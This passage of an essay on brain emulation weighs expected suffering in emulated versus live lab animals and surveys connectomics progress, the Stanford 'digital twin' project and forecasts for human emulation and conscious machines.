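Expected hours of suffering are most useful for comparing two ways of doing the same thing, because a rough estimate may then be enough. Suppose a laboratory can test a drug on live mice, which it thinks are 90 per cent likely to be able to suffer, or on emulated mice, which it thinks are 5 per cent likely to. For 1,000 hours of the same treatment, the expected suffering is 900 hours with live mice and 50 with emulations. The emulations would be the better choice even if the estimate for them were ten times too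 low. Excessive caution about emulations could therefore hurt animals by leading laboratories to keep using live ones.

### Brain emulation in 2026

No agency could run Chalmers's experiment today. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that the largest complete map of a nervous system, by number of neurons, is of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons, and they write that modelling it "remains out of reach". According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain. People have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole human brain in that much detail would take up at least two billion terabytes.

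A map of which neurons connect to which also isn't an emulation. Mineault explains that it leaves out the strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. A researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute wants to add the chemistry of every connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Nobody has all of this, even for a worm or a fly.

Some projects with similar names have a different aim. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that it will be an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such scans can't pick out single neurons. The model may learn to predict brain activity very well, but it would be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, and nobody should treat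 it as a copy of anyone.

Forecasts put human brain emulation further away than most AI technology. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, written by a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, says the first human brain running on a computer is likely within the next few decades, though not in the next few years. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives a few decades, but the institute helped write the same report, so its estimate is hardly independent. Both forecasts come from people who work on the problem and may be optimistic about it.

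Other kinds of computer system may become conscious before emulations do. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* gave a median estimate of a 20 per cent chance that a computer system of any kind would have subjective experience by 2030, and a 65 per cent chance by 2100. The researchers had chosen many of these experts for their interest in the subject.

Emulations of small animals will almost certainly come before human ones. Google's researchers and their partners expect to publish a fully checked map of a larval zebrafish brain, and have already released a preliminary dataset that combines the wiring and activity of a single fish's brain. If someone turns such data into a working emulation, the first victim of simulated pain may be a fish a few millimetres long. It would have no human face or voice, and the laboratory would have to decide whether to give it a painkiller.
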